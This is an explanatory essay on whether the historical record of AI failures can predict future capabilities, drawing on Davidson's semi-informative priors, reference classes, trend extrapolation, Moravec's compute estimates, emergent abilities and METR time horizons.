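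In a shorter account, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson imagines someone who sees a building that has stood for a month and concludes that it will probably stand for about another month. The conclusion is silly because we know that most buildings stand for years. Laplace's rule works only when the length of the record is the main thing we know.

Davidson's correction is to replace the 2 in Laplace's formula with a number, *m*, chosen to reflect how hard the task looked at the start:

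*chance that the next trial succeeds after N failures = 1/(N + m)*

Before any failures, N is 0, so the first-trial probability is 1/*m*. Laplace's rule is the special case where *m* is 2. The chance that the first N trials all fail is (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 1 + N), which gives the 299/349 above. The chance of success within the first *m* − 1 trials is one half, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 means a median wait of 299 years from the start.

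If *m* is 100, the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/164, and the chance by the end of 2036 was about 9 per cent, less than half of what Laplace's rule gives for the same record. The new formula also removes the problem with units, because someone who switches from years to months can choose a smaller first-trial probability to match, and the forecast stays almost the same.

A low first-trial probability also makes each failure less informative. Davidson imagines a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If the traveller initially put the chance of rain on any given day at 1/2, the estimate falls to 1/12. If the initial estimate was 1/50, it falls only to 1/60.

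The speed of this change also depends on how sure the forecaster was of the starting figure. Davidson represents this certainty as a number of "virtual successes", which are imaginary observations counted alongside the real ones. The formula above assumes one. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a forecaster starts at 1/100 and then sees 100 failures. The estimate falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten. Davidson thought values between 0.5 and 1 were reasonable for AGI, and found that the choice made little difference when the first-trial probability was low.

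### Choosing the numbers

The first-trial probability matters most, and the history of AI cannot supply it, because it is supposed to describe what someone should have believed before the work began. Davidson estimated it from four reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some way:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. He gave this class the most weight and used it to argue for at least a 5 per cent chance of AGI within the first 50 years of work.
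- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** He counted only two such changes, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and concluded that the first-trial probability should be below about 1/130.
- **Other transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020.** If he gave all of them high probabilities, he would predict more breakthroughs than anyone should expect, so this class also sets an upper limit.
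- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians solve about 1 in 170 of the open ones each year. He thought this was the least informative comparison, although it had the best data.

From these he chose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single figure. He called all of the arguments fairly weak and said a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. His list of technologies includes only successes, which makes ambitious research look easier than it is, and he tried to allow for this. Reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, cheap gold from lead and flying to the moon. Most of those are still unfulfilled, so a forecaster who relied on them would start with a much lower probability.

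The forecaster must also choose when to start counting failures. Davidson mostly used 1956. If the count starts in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable, there are only 20 failures by 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the later start raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9 to 12 per cent.

The last choice is what to count as a trial. A calendar year is the simplest option, but a year in which a handful of people worked on AI was probably less likely to produce AGI than a year in which thousands did. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a percentage increase in the total years researchers had worked on AI, or in the computation used for the largest AI systems. Growth in computation is a reason to give recent years more weight than early ones. His central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4 per cent with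 calendar years, 8 per cent with researcher-years and 15 per cent with computation.

He estimated an overall 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, within a range of 1 to 18 per cent. He gave equal starting weight to the three kinds of trial and 10 per cent to the possibility that AGI is impossible, then adjusted the weights according to how well each version had predicted the failure to build AGI up to 2020. His central estimate for 2100 was 20 per cent.

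### What the failure up to 2020 can justify

The formula can separate the effect of the record from the effect of the starting assumptions. The middle column below gives the chance of AGI in the first 16 years of research, before any failures. The last column gives the chance in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, after 64 failures.

| First-trial probability | First 16 years of research | 2021 to 2036, after 64 failures |
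| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Fifty years of failure should sharply reduce high forecasts but hardly affect low ones. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI by 2020 is a good reason not to put its chance of arriving by 2036 above about 15 per cent, but does not justify going below 5 per cent. Someone may have good reasons for saying 1 per cent, but they would need to rely on something other than the length of the record, such as an initial belief that AGI would take a thousand years.

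Counting many more years of failure changes the forecasts little. Davidson tried start dates as early as 5000 BC, giving less weight to ancient years because technology advanced slowly then. This lowered the high forecasts towards 5 per cent but took none below 1 per cent.

He also tested the record as evidence that AGI is impossible. He gave impossibility a starting probability of 20 per cent, which 64 failures raised to 23 per cent with a first-trial probability of 1/300, 29 per cent with 1/100 and 67 per cent with 1/10. Oddly, greater optimism at the start can lead to a lower forecast. With the same 20 per cent starting point, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7.9 per cent if the first-trial probability is 1/50 but only 5.9 per cent if it is 1/10, because the failures are then much stronger evidence that AGI is impossible.

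Davidson thought the rise to 67 per cent was implausibly large and treated it as a reason to reject such high first-trial probabilities. A defender of the argument from the record could fairly reply that this step assumes failure is not strong evidence of impossibility, which is the point in dispute. But the defender would still have to explain why anyone in 1956 should have thought that, if AGI was possible at all, it had a one-in-ten chance of arriving in the first year and an even chance of arriving within nine. Some early researchers were very optimistic, but their optimism is a poor guide to how hard the problem was.

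### Research is not a series of independent trials

Laplace's rule and Davidson's version both treat research as a series of separate attempts with the same unknown chance of success. But in real research, later work builds on earlier work, and a project that needs ten discoveries cannot succeed in its first year.

In an online discussion of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, one commenter argued that the model fails except over very short periods. Thomas Edison's work on the light bulb might fit it, because he tried one variation after another over a fairly short time. But his work was a small part of the history of electric lighting, and long-lived bulbs went into mass production nearly a century after the first research prototype. The chance of success cannot have been constant over that century.

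Davidson accepted that the assumption was unrealistic but thought it mattered less than it seemed to. One simple fix is to start counting in 1966, if AGI had no real chance in the first ten years. He admitted this was not fully satisfactory, since the chance would have risen gradually rather than jumping in a single year.

His more important reply was to build models in which AGI requires several separate achievements. He set each model to give the same chance of AGI in the first hundred years as his simple one. Success was much less likely in the early decades and somewhat more likely later. Requiring two achievements raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 5.4 per cent, and requiring a hundred raised it to 6.9 per cent. When the achievements had to come in a fixed order, after about fifty years the yearly chance of success was within a factor of two of the simple model's. He concluded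 that his results depended mainly on his inputs and only slightly on the form of the model, though he said this argument was not conclusive.

The models agree because Davidson assumed only that at least one achievement was missing in 2020. If we know that several are missing, the forecast can be much lower. He gave an example in which each missing achievement has a first-trial probability of 1/2 and remains unsolved after 64 years of work. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 20 per cent if one is missing, 4 per cent if two are and 0.8 per cent if three are. Knowing that several are missing gives a sceptic a much better argument than the lack of success alone, but it supports "not soon" far more than "never". With three missing, the chance of success by 2120 is still 22 per cent. The example also assumes that the achievements are unrelated, so that solving 997 out of 1,000 would give us no evidence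 about the last three.

If research proceeds in stages, fifty years without success is weaker evidence that X is impossible. Nobody should have expected success in the early years, when most of the stages were still ahead, so those failures are very weak evidence about whether X is possible. Failure might have been informative in only ten or twenty of the fifty years.

### What Davidson left out

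The person in Davidson's thought experiment doesn't know what AI systems can do, how quickly they are improving or how they work. Davidson also excluded the opinions of AI researchers, estimates of how much computation AGI would need, and any theorems or physical limits that might rule it out. He left all this out because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust with whatever other evidence they trusted. He added that the method is of little use when progress towards a goal can be measured directly, as with the number of transistors on a chip.

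He did suggest a way to make such an adjustment. In 2021 AI systems were still far from matching people at tasks such as running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research, so he thought AGI was less likely in the next few years than his formula implied. Assuming that it would not arrive by 2025 lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8 to 4.6 per cent.

That year has now passed without AGI in his sense, so someone using his method in 2026 might take 4.6 per cent as the right figure. Much of the fall, though, comes from having fewer years left before 2036. In the calendar-year version with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the estimate falls from 4.2 to 2.9 per cent. It would still have rounded to 2.9 per cent if the five extra failures had not lowered the yearly chance.

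More importantly, the calculation treats 2021 to 2025 as five identical failures, so it would give the same answer whether progress had stopped completely or AI had come to do all but the last few tasks in Davidson's definition. His comparison between AI systems and people needs repeating with the systems of 2026, and the result could now raise the forecast instead of lowering it. The direction and stall forms of the argument also depend on how AI has progressed. Davidson excluded that evidence, so his figures cannot show whether either form is right.

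## Whether past computers are a fair sample of future ones

The calculations so far treat each year of failure as another trial of the same kind. That is reasonable only if the machines of different years are alike in whatever matters for X. The argument's third premise also assumes that all future machines will be like them in those respects.

As Henderson explains in *The Problem of Induction*, the philosopher David Hume held that any inference from observed to unobserved cases, such as from past computers to future ones, relies on the principle that the unobserved cases will resemble the observed ones. We can't prove this principle by logic, because there is no contradiction in supposing that nature will change. Arguing for it from experience would be circular, because every argument from experience already assumes it. But if Hume's problem defeats the inference about computers, it also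 defeats the inference that the next loaf of bread will nourish us, and every forecast that AI will succeed. It therefore gives no reason to favor either pessimism or optimism about AI, so we can set it aside and ask why some inductions are better than others.

### "Cannot do X" and "cannot do X with a small memory"

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why an observed case supports some generalizations but not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that a piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but a man in a room who is a third son does not support the claim that all the men in the room are third sons. The two inferences have the same form, so their form cannot explain why only one is good. Goodman called a property projectible if its past instances support predictions about new ones.

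He also invented the property "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, any emerald first examined after the date will be blue.

Computers provide a less contrived example. Suppose a critic in 1965 notices that no computer has ever transcribed continuous speech from people it has not heard before, and that everyone who tried used a machine with less than a megabyte (a million bytes) of memory. Two generalisations fit this record:

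- No computer can transcribe such speech.
- No computer with less than a megabyte of memory can transcribe such speech.

A critic who has only seen computers with little memory fail at a task could conclude that no computer can do it, or only that computers with so little memory can't. Every failure supports both claims. They differ only about computers with more memory, and the critic's record contains none of those. If no computer can do the task, the larger machines will fail too, but the narrower claim leaves that open.

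In 1992, a group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, a program that transcribed continuous speech from any English speaker, with a vocabulary of several thousand words. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, describes its hardware as a workstation that carried out 15 million instructions per second (15 MIPS), with extra signal-processing circuits. His rule of thumb of one megabyte of memory per MIPS suggests that the workstation had about 15 megabytes. Sphinx II refuted the claim about all computers but not the claim about small ones.

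The critic's record of failures would not have justified optimism either. The failures were all on small machines, so they could not show whether no computer can do the task or whether computers fail below a megabyte and succeed above it. The second claim contradicts the first, which makes it the closer parallel to grue.

Goodman's solution was to prefer terms that people have often used in past predictions. This rules out "grue", but it doesn't help much here, because engineers regularly make predictions about both computers and memory. A more useful test is to ask what would have happened in other circumstances. If the object in my hand were copper, it would conduct electricity, but walking into the room would not make a stranger a third son. Similarly, we can ask whether the computers of 1965 would still have failed with a thousand times as much memory, but to answer that we need to know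 why they failed.

### Which class the next computer belongs to

The same difficulty arises when someone tries to turn the record into a probability. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, describes how the probability of an event can change with the way we classify it. The next AI system will be a computer, a digital computer and probably a neural network whose connection strengths are set by training on examples, and these classes have different records.

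According to Moravec, good programs for reading printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s and relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters, with very little learning. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Anyone judging computers' reading ability by the hand-coded programs alone would have underestimated the ones that learned.

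The choice of class can greatly change a forecast. Suppose no computer of any kind has done X by the end of 2026. The table gives the chance that one will do X within the next ten years under Laplace's rule, and under Davidson's version with a first-trial probability of 1/300.

| Class, and the year its record starts | Years of failure | Laplace's rule | Davidson's version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
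| Digital computers with stored programs, 1948 | 78 | 11% | 2.6% |
| AI programs, 1956 | 70 | 12% | 2.6% |
| Large trained neural networks, 2012 | 14 | 40% | 3.1% |
| Language models at least as large as GPT-3, 2020 | 6 | 59% | 3.2% |

Under Laplace's rule, the forecast ranges from 11 to 59 per cent, although the facts about X are the same in every row. A hopeful forecaster can always choose the newest class, since every new design starts a class with no failures, and a doubtful forecaster can choose the oldest.

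Davidson's version seems to remove the problem only because the table uses 1/300 throughout. A trained network might have a much better chance of doing X than a hand-written program, and if so, it should have a higher first-trial probability. We would again need to know why the earlier programs failed.

Better statistics will not settle whether past computers are a fair sample of future ones, because whether computers will ever do a particular task is an individual case. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case.

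### Why past computers lacked the ability

The best test is usually to ask why past computers could not do a task. Their failure is evidence that later computers will also fail if the cause is something every computer shares, but not if it was a quantity or method that has since changed, such as memory, speed, training data or the way people write programs. This resembles the philosopher John Norton's view that inductions depend on facts about their particular subject.

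Researchers can sometimes tell why machines fail at a task before any machine succeeds at it. In the 1990s, programs could find three-dimensional objects in a cluttered bin, but they took about an hour at 10 MIPS. Moravec concluded that 10,000 MIPS would be enough, since the same work would then take less than four seconds. Robots could not yet find objects in clutter quickly enough to be useful because computers were too slow for the programs that already existed.

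Turing proved that every digital computer will fail on certain questions about machines. Making computers larger or faster does not remove that limit, so in this case future digital computers will be unable to do what past ones could not.

A feature that all computers share may not be what makes them fail at a task. Some people argue that digital computers cannot imitate the nervous system because they move in jumps between separate states and the nervous system does not. Turing replied with the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. A digital computer cannot predict exactly what the analyser will answer when asked for the value of pi, but it can choose at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16, picking 3.14 a little over half the time. A questioner would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. This reply addresses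 objections about what a questioner can observe, but not the objection that computers cannot feel anything.

Explaining past failures by their cause is as easy to abuse as Papert's appeal to small machines. Until a machine succeeds at a task, any explanation of why earlier machines failed at it is a hypothesis, and removing one obstacle may reveal another. Even a correct explanation shows only that the old failures are poor evidence about new machines, not that the new machines will succeed. If nobody knows the cause, the record of failures should still be weighted by its likelihood ratio.

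### A limit of programs or a limit of machines

Turing's reply to Lovelace depends on a property of digital computers that he called universality. A table can describe any machine with a finite number of separate states by listing the next state for each state and input. His example was a wheel that clicks round through three positions, with a lever that can stop it and a lamp that lights in one position. A computer with the wheel's table in its memory can look up each step and reproduce what the wheel does. The same method works for any machine of this type if the computer has enough storage and speed.

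Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine was therefore about the programs people knew how to write, and it set no limit on the machine.

GPT-3 shows how much storage and speed a program can need. At 16 bits for each of its 175 billion numbers, it needs about 17 million times as much storage as the Manchester machine of 1950 had. Producing one word, or part of a word, takes roughly two operations for each number, so a 1-MIPS computer with enough storage would need about four days per word. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ operations, which would take the same computer about 10 billion years. An old computer with enough storage could therefore have run GPT-3 in principle, but nobody could have trained it on one.

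All digital computers are equivalent in what they could do with the right program, but the record of past computers covers only the programs that people have run. Their equivalence therefore doesn't show that old computers are a fair sample of new ones. Turing put the number of possible states of the Manchester machine at about 10 to the power of 50,000. Most of these would be useless as programs, but people have tried only a tiny share of the rest, and they chose them according to what they already knew and wanted.

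A universal computer with enough memory and time can imitate any machine with discrete states. This doesn't show that a computer can do a given task, because there may be no such machine that can do it.

### Fifty years are not fifty equal samples

Some years also test an idea much more thoroughly than others. Suppose that the computation people use grows by a factor of *g* each year, and that they used an amount *C* in the latest year. The total they have ever used is then

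*C + C/g + C/g² + … = C × g/(g − 1)*

Dividing *C* by this total gives the latest year's share:

*share of the latest year = 1 − 1/g*

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the latest year accounts for 80 per cent of all the computation ever used to train them. Epoch AI gives a range of four to six for the growth factor, which puts the share between 75 and 83 per cent.

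The answer is different for other measures of computation:

| What is growing | Growth per year | Share of the latest year | Share of the latest two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computation used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 80% | 96% |
| Computation used to train AI models, since 2010 | 4.4× | 77% | 95% |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5× | 60% | 84% |

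The 80 per cent figure is right only if the number of large training runs stays about the same from year to year, because Epoch AI's growth rate describes the size of runs. It also covers only part of AI computing, since Epoch AI thinks most computing power for AI probably does not go to the frontier laboratories. For AI as a whole, 60 per cent may be a better guide. These estimates do not depend on steady growth since 1950, because the early years add so little to the total.

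If X depends on large-scale training, most of the years from 1976 to 2025 hardly tested whether computers could do it. A failure by the largest systems of 2026 would be better evidence than all fifty of those years, because it would come from a much more serious attempt. But it would go out of date quickly, because if training computation grows fivefold each year, the next year will use four times as much as all previous years combined.

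Putting these amounts straight into Laplace's rule would be a mistake. If every unit of computation were a trial, the rule would give about an 80 per cent chance of success in the coming year for any X that computers still lack. It would have given about the same chance in every earlier year of fivefold growth, and been wrong about those X each time. Davidson avoids this problem by using percentage increases in computation as trials. A fivefold increase then adds the same number of trials whenever it happens, and a year with no increase adds none.

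Moravec found that the computing power available to individual AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS between 1960 and 1990, while the power of computers in general grew a hundred-thousandfold. In the 1950s, the few AI centres had some of the largest computers in existence. Later, funding fell and more research groups had to share it, so they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A 1-MIPS computer cost about $100,000 in the early 1980s and $1,000 by 1990. After 1990, the power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

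Computer chess was the main visible exception to AI research's reliance on small computers, because companies lent chess projects their best machines for publicity. Chess programs went from playing very poorly in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. This suggests that small computers were holding back other AI research too. The comparison is imperfect because chess has exact rules and some of the machines used chips designed for it. Moravec also credited a few good ideas for the progress.

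### How far short the old machines fell

Moravec estimated the brain's processing power from that of the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. On this estimate, the computers used for AI from 1960 to 1990 had a hundred-millionth of the brain's processing power, and those of 1998 had 1/200,000 of it.

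The figure depends on how it is estimated. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that his first estimate, from the early 1970s, was a million MIPS. He got 10 million when he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and 100 million when he scaled up by volume. He accepted that even 100 million MIPS was probably too little to simulate every neuron individually. It allows only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, so it would be enough only if efficient programs can reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

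John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, disagreed much more strongly. He thought the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, even Moravec's lowest figure was about a million times too high. An error that large is conceivable because a brain's processing power is a poor guide to the power a computer needs for a particular task. Moravec himself estimated that people do general calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, so a tiny computer can easily beat a brain at arithmetic.

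Moravec thought the early machines were far too weak, and McCarthy thought researchers lacked the necessary ideas. Either obstacle can change, so neither explanation gives the argument from the record much support. McCarthy's leaves more room for a very long wait, because computing power had been growing for decades, while nobody can predict from a trend when new ideas will arrive.

### Absences that survive a change of method

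A defender of the argument can accept all this and rely only on abilities that computers still lack after several changes of method. Repeated failure under different methods is better evidence than a long failure under one, because a flaw in any single method can't explain all the failures.

The failure of several methods to produce an ability X is stronger evidence that X is impossible if the methods failed for separate reasons. Suppose that each method would have had a 30 per cent chance of producing X if X were possible. If three methods fail independently, the chance of all three failing is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.9 in favour of "impossible". Someone who initially put the probability that X is impossible at 10 per cent should raise it to about 24 per cent. But if all three methods failed because of the same shortage, they count as only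 one failure, and the probability should rise to just 14 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent would take about 19 independent failures, and it is hard to name that many distinct methods in the history of AI.

In 1995, computers' difficulty with seeing and handling objects looked like good evidence that past computers were a fair sample of future ones, because it had lasted through three lines of research. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, Moravec (1995) described these lines of research, all pursued since the Second World War: electronic circuits that imitated nervous systems, programs that reasoned with symbols, and robots with cameras and arms. Carnegie Mellon had computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but no robot could see and grasp the pieces on a real board as well as an average person.

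However, Moravec also thought that matching the retina alone would take a billion computations a second, about a thousand times what most AI computers could do before 1990. The methods had changed, but the computers were too weak for any of them, so the three failures were closer to one failure than to three independent ones.

A stronger case that AI will never do X would need a fixed definition of X and serious attempts using hand-written rules, search through many possibilities, and learning from examples. Computing power and data would have to grow many times over between those attempts, so that a shortage of either could not easily explain every failure. Performance at X would also have to stay flat on a measure fine enough to show partial progress, even as the same methods improved related abilities. It would then be reasonable to suspect a cause that all these computers share, and to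 look for it.

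## How far a trend in computing can be extrapolated

The direction and stall forms of the argument are forecasts. Someone who says that computers have become faster without getting closer to X is predicting that they will continue to get no closer. Someone who says that research has hit a limit is predicting that progress will not resume. Researchers have tested forecasts like these on other technologies, so we can see how quickly such forecasts go wrong.

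### Technology trends as random walks

Farmer and Lafond ran the best-known test of trend extrapolation in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They collected the yearly costs of 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and polystyrene, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each of these, they picked a past year and forecast later costs from only a few years of data up to that point.

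Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

*log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock*

Taking the logarithm of cost turns a constant percentage fall into a straight line. Shocks in this model are permanent because each year's change starts from the previous year's cost. The forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes to estimate the drift, then extends the line τ years ahead.

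The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks pile up for τ years, and the estimated drift is slightly off, which matters more the further the line goes. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, then

*variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)*

Having to estimate *K* from the same data adds about 4 per cent to this when *m* is 50. The typical error is the square root of the variance. With fifty years of data it grows as follows:

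| Years ahead (τ) | τ + τ²/50 | Typical error, in yearly shocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 12 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 10 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 32 |

The error in extrapolating a trend grows without limit as the forecast reaches further ahead. In a ten-year forecast, most of the error comes from new shocks. In a 200-year forecast, four-fifths of the error variance comes from not knowing the trend's average rate of change (its drift) exactly.

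To apply this to the direction form, suppose that some measure of ability at X has gone up and down for fifty years without rising overall, and that a machine could do X if the measure rose by ten times the size of a typical yearly shock. The model gives a 0.2 per cent chance that the measure will be above that level in ten years, 16 per cent in fifty years and 38 per cent in 200, and the chance keeps rising towards one half. A flat record is therefore good evidence that machines will not do X in the next decade, but extrapolating it does not show that they never will. A record that moved steadily away from X would support a stronger conclusion, but the direction form does not claim that computers are getting worse at X.

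These figures understate how far off forecasts are likely to be. Farmer and Lafond found that real squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Their main tests also stopped at 20 years ahead, so the figures for 50 and 200 years assume that the same process continues far beyond that.

The study is also limited as evidence for optimism, because it covers what technologies cost, which is easier to measure than what they can do. The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped include nuclear power, which became more expensive. Their results show that technologies already improving tend to keep improving, but not that every technology eventually improves.

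### Stalls and breaks

A trend can resume after a stall. The cost of solar panels fell by about 10 per cent a year on average from 1980 to 2013, but it stopped falling for several years in the 2000s, as manufacturers ran short of refined silicon. It fell steeply soon afterwards, so the stall was not a limit. Even so, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

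Other stalls last, as with coal, which after inflation cost about the same in the early 2010s as in 1890. Farmer and Lafond argue that coal power cannot become much cheaper, because fuel makes up about 40 per cent of its cost and power stations already turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. Even a spectacular improvement would only double the electricity they get from each tonne of coal. This is a much better argument for a limit than the flat price alone, because Farmer and Lafond identify the part of the cost that cannot shrink much.

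The rapid rise in processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, ended around 2004. Intel's Pentium processors went from 66 megahertz (million steps a second) in 1993 to 3.8 gigahertz (billion steps a second) in 2004, a 58-fold rise in eleven years. At that rate they would have passed 12,000 gigahertz by 2026, but the fastest desktop processors reach about 6 gigahertz. The rise ended because shrinking the transistors no longer saved enough power to make up for running them faster, so chips that kept to the trend would have overheated.

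Total performance kept rising anyway, because engineers made many processors work at once. The fastest supercomputer of November 2004, IBM's BlueGene/L, did about 71 trillion calculations a second with processors that ran at only 0.7 gigahertz. El Capitan, the fastest in November 2024, did about 25,000 times as many. Many processors help only when the work can be divided among them, but training a neural network can be divided well.

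Progress toward a goal can continue after one method of reaching it stops improving. Someone in 2005 who predicted that single processors would not get much faster was right, but would have been wrong to conclude that computers as a whole had nearly stopped improving. Someone who extended the clock-speed trend would also have been wrong, by a factor of about 2,000.

Some slowdowns do mathematically imply a limit. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that AI systems often make easy gains at first and then struggle. If each generation improves by half as much as the last, a system may never double its ability, even over infinitely many generations. For example, a system that starts at 1 and gains a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, never reaches 2.

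A record of shrinking gains rarely shows whether progress has a limit. Suppose performance starts at 1. If the gains are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, the total never passes 2. If they are a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total eventually passes any level. After two improvements the totals are 1.75 and 1.83, too close to tell apart with a rough measure, but after ten they are 2.00 and 3.02. A critic therefore has to know the rule behind the gains before concluding from a slowdown that AI will never reach a given level.

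Walsh, an AI researcher, was arguing against runaway growth in machine intelligence. He still expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years.

### Would the trend have appeared in a different history?

When nobody knows what causes a trend, it is hard to judge whether it will last. For such cases, Armstrong and colleagues suggest a test they call counterfactual resiliency, which involves imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have appeared.

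They think Moore's law does well on this test, because they found it hard to think of any reliable way to break the trend as long as technological civilisation survived. Someone might argue that it needs a free market, in which case the test has uncovered a hidden assumption.

Extrapolating a trend in computing differs from the approach of the economist Robin Hanson, who used the dates of past transformations, such as the rise of farming and of industry, to predict when the next would come and how fast it would be. The Industrial Revolution might have started earlier, in ancient Greece, or later, if Europe had lacked coal. If so, the dates are partly accidental, and there is less reason to expect the next transformation to fit the pattern.

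The test depends on people's opinions about histories that nobody can observe, and Armstrong and colleagues present it as a new method that needs refining. It is still useful for assessing the argument from the record. A limit that follows from a proof, like Turing's, would hold in any history. AI's failures between 1960 and 1990 look much less resilient than Moore's law, because with a few richer sponsors, researchers might have had faster computers than the 1-MIPS machines Moravec described, and some of those failures might have been successes.

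### Faster is not the same as more able

The direction form is right that a trend in inputs such as speed, memory and computation is not a trend in ability. Walsh, adapting an example from the writer Vernor Vinge, argues that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

To get from Moore's law to a forecast about X, we also need to know how performance at X depends on the inputs. Optimists who say that X must be coming because chips are getting faster leave this out, as do critics who say that more speed and memory cannot help with X. Sometimes a system does need more of the same input. Walsh quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that neural networks had not been breaking records in continuous speech recognition because "they were not big enough".

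### How an ability can improve while the score stays at zero

Measuring ability directly also has a problem. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. If a machine gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*²⁰.

| Reliability per step | Completes all 20 steps | Completes a 5-step version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | about 1 in a million | 3% |
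| 0.8 | 1.2% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 59% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 95% |

A floor effect occurs when a score stays near zero while the underlying ability rises. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps, all of which a machine must get right, and its reliability on each step rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.8 over thirty years. If researchers gave the machine 20 such tasks at the end of that time, it would still most likely fail them all, and a critic could truthfully report that it had scored zero for three decades. A further rise in reliability to 0.99 would then take it from almost complete failure to success about four times out of five.

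The calculation assumes that the machine never corrects its mistakes. If it is right 90 per cent of the time and corrects half of its errors, its reliability rises to 95 per cent and its chance of finishing the task triples to 36 per cent. Recent AI models seem to have improved partly in this way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper by the non-profit organisation METR, attributes their growing success on long tasks mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with improved reasoning and use of tools.

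A run of zeros is not evidence of hidden progress either, because a machine stuck at 0.5 for thirty years would have produced almost the same record. On the shorter version of the task, a machine that improved from 0.5 to 0.8 would go from 3 to 33 per cent, while the stuck machine would stay at 3 per cent. Using the direction form to say that machines have come no nearer therefore requires a measure on which they score above zero.

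### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued over a similar problem in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had. For instance, GPT-3 models below a certain size got almost no answers right on some arithmetic tasks, but accuracy rose sharply above that size, which extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted.

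Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the apparent jumps in ability came from the scoring. If a sum earns credit only when every digit is right, the score stays near zero until the model is good at each digit. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, performance rose smoothly with model size. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

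Later work still found some jumps in ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text during training. Even with smoother scoring, models did no better than guessing on some tests until their predictions reached a certain quality. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that extra training on a task made the jump appear in weaker models, which let them predict the jump in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

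Only some sudden gains result from how tests are scored, and researchers can foresee some sudden gains a short way ahead. In all these cases, the smaller models' failure was poor evidence that larger ones would fail.

### How the choice of years changes a forecast

METR's own measure avoids much of the floor effect by using tasks of very different lengths. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes a set of tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours, so a model that fails every long task can still score on the short ones. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on the tasks, runs each model about eight times on each one, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

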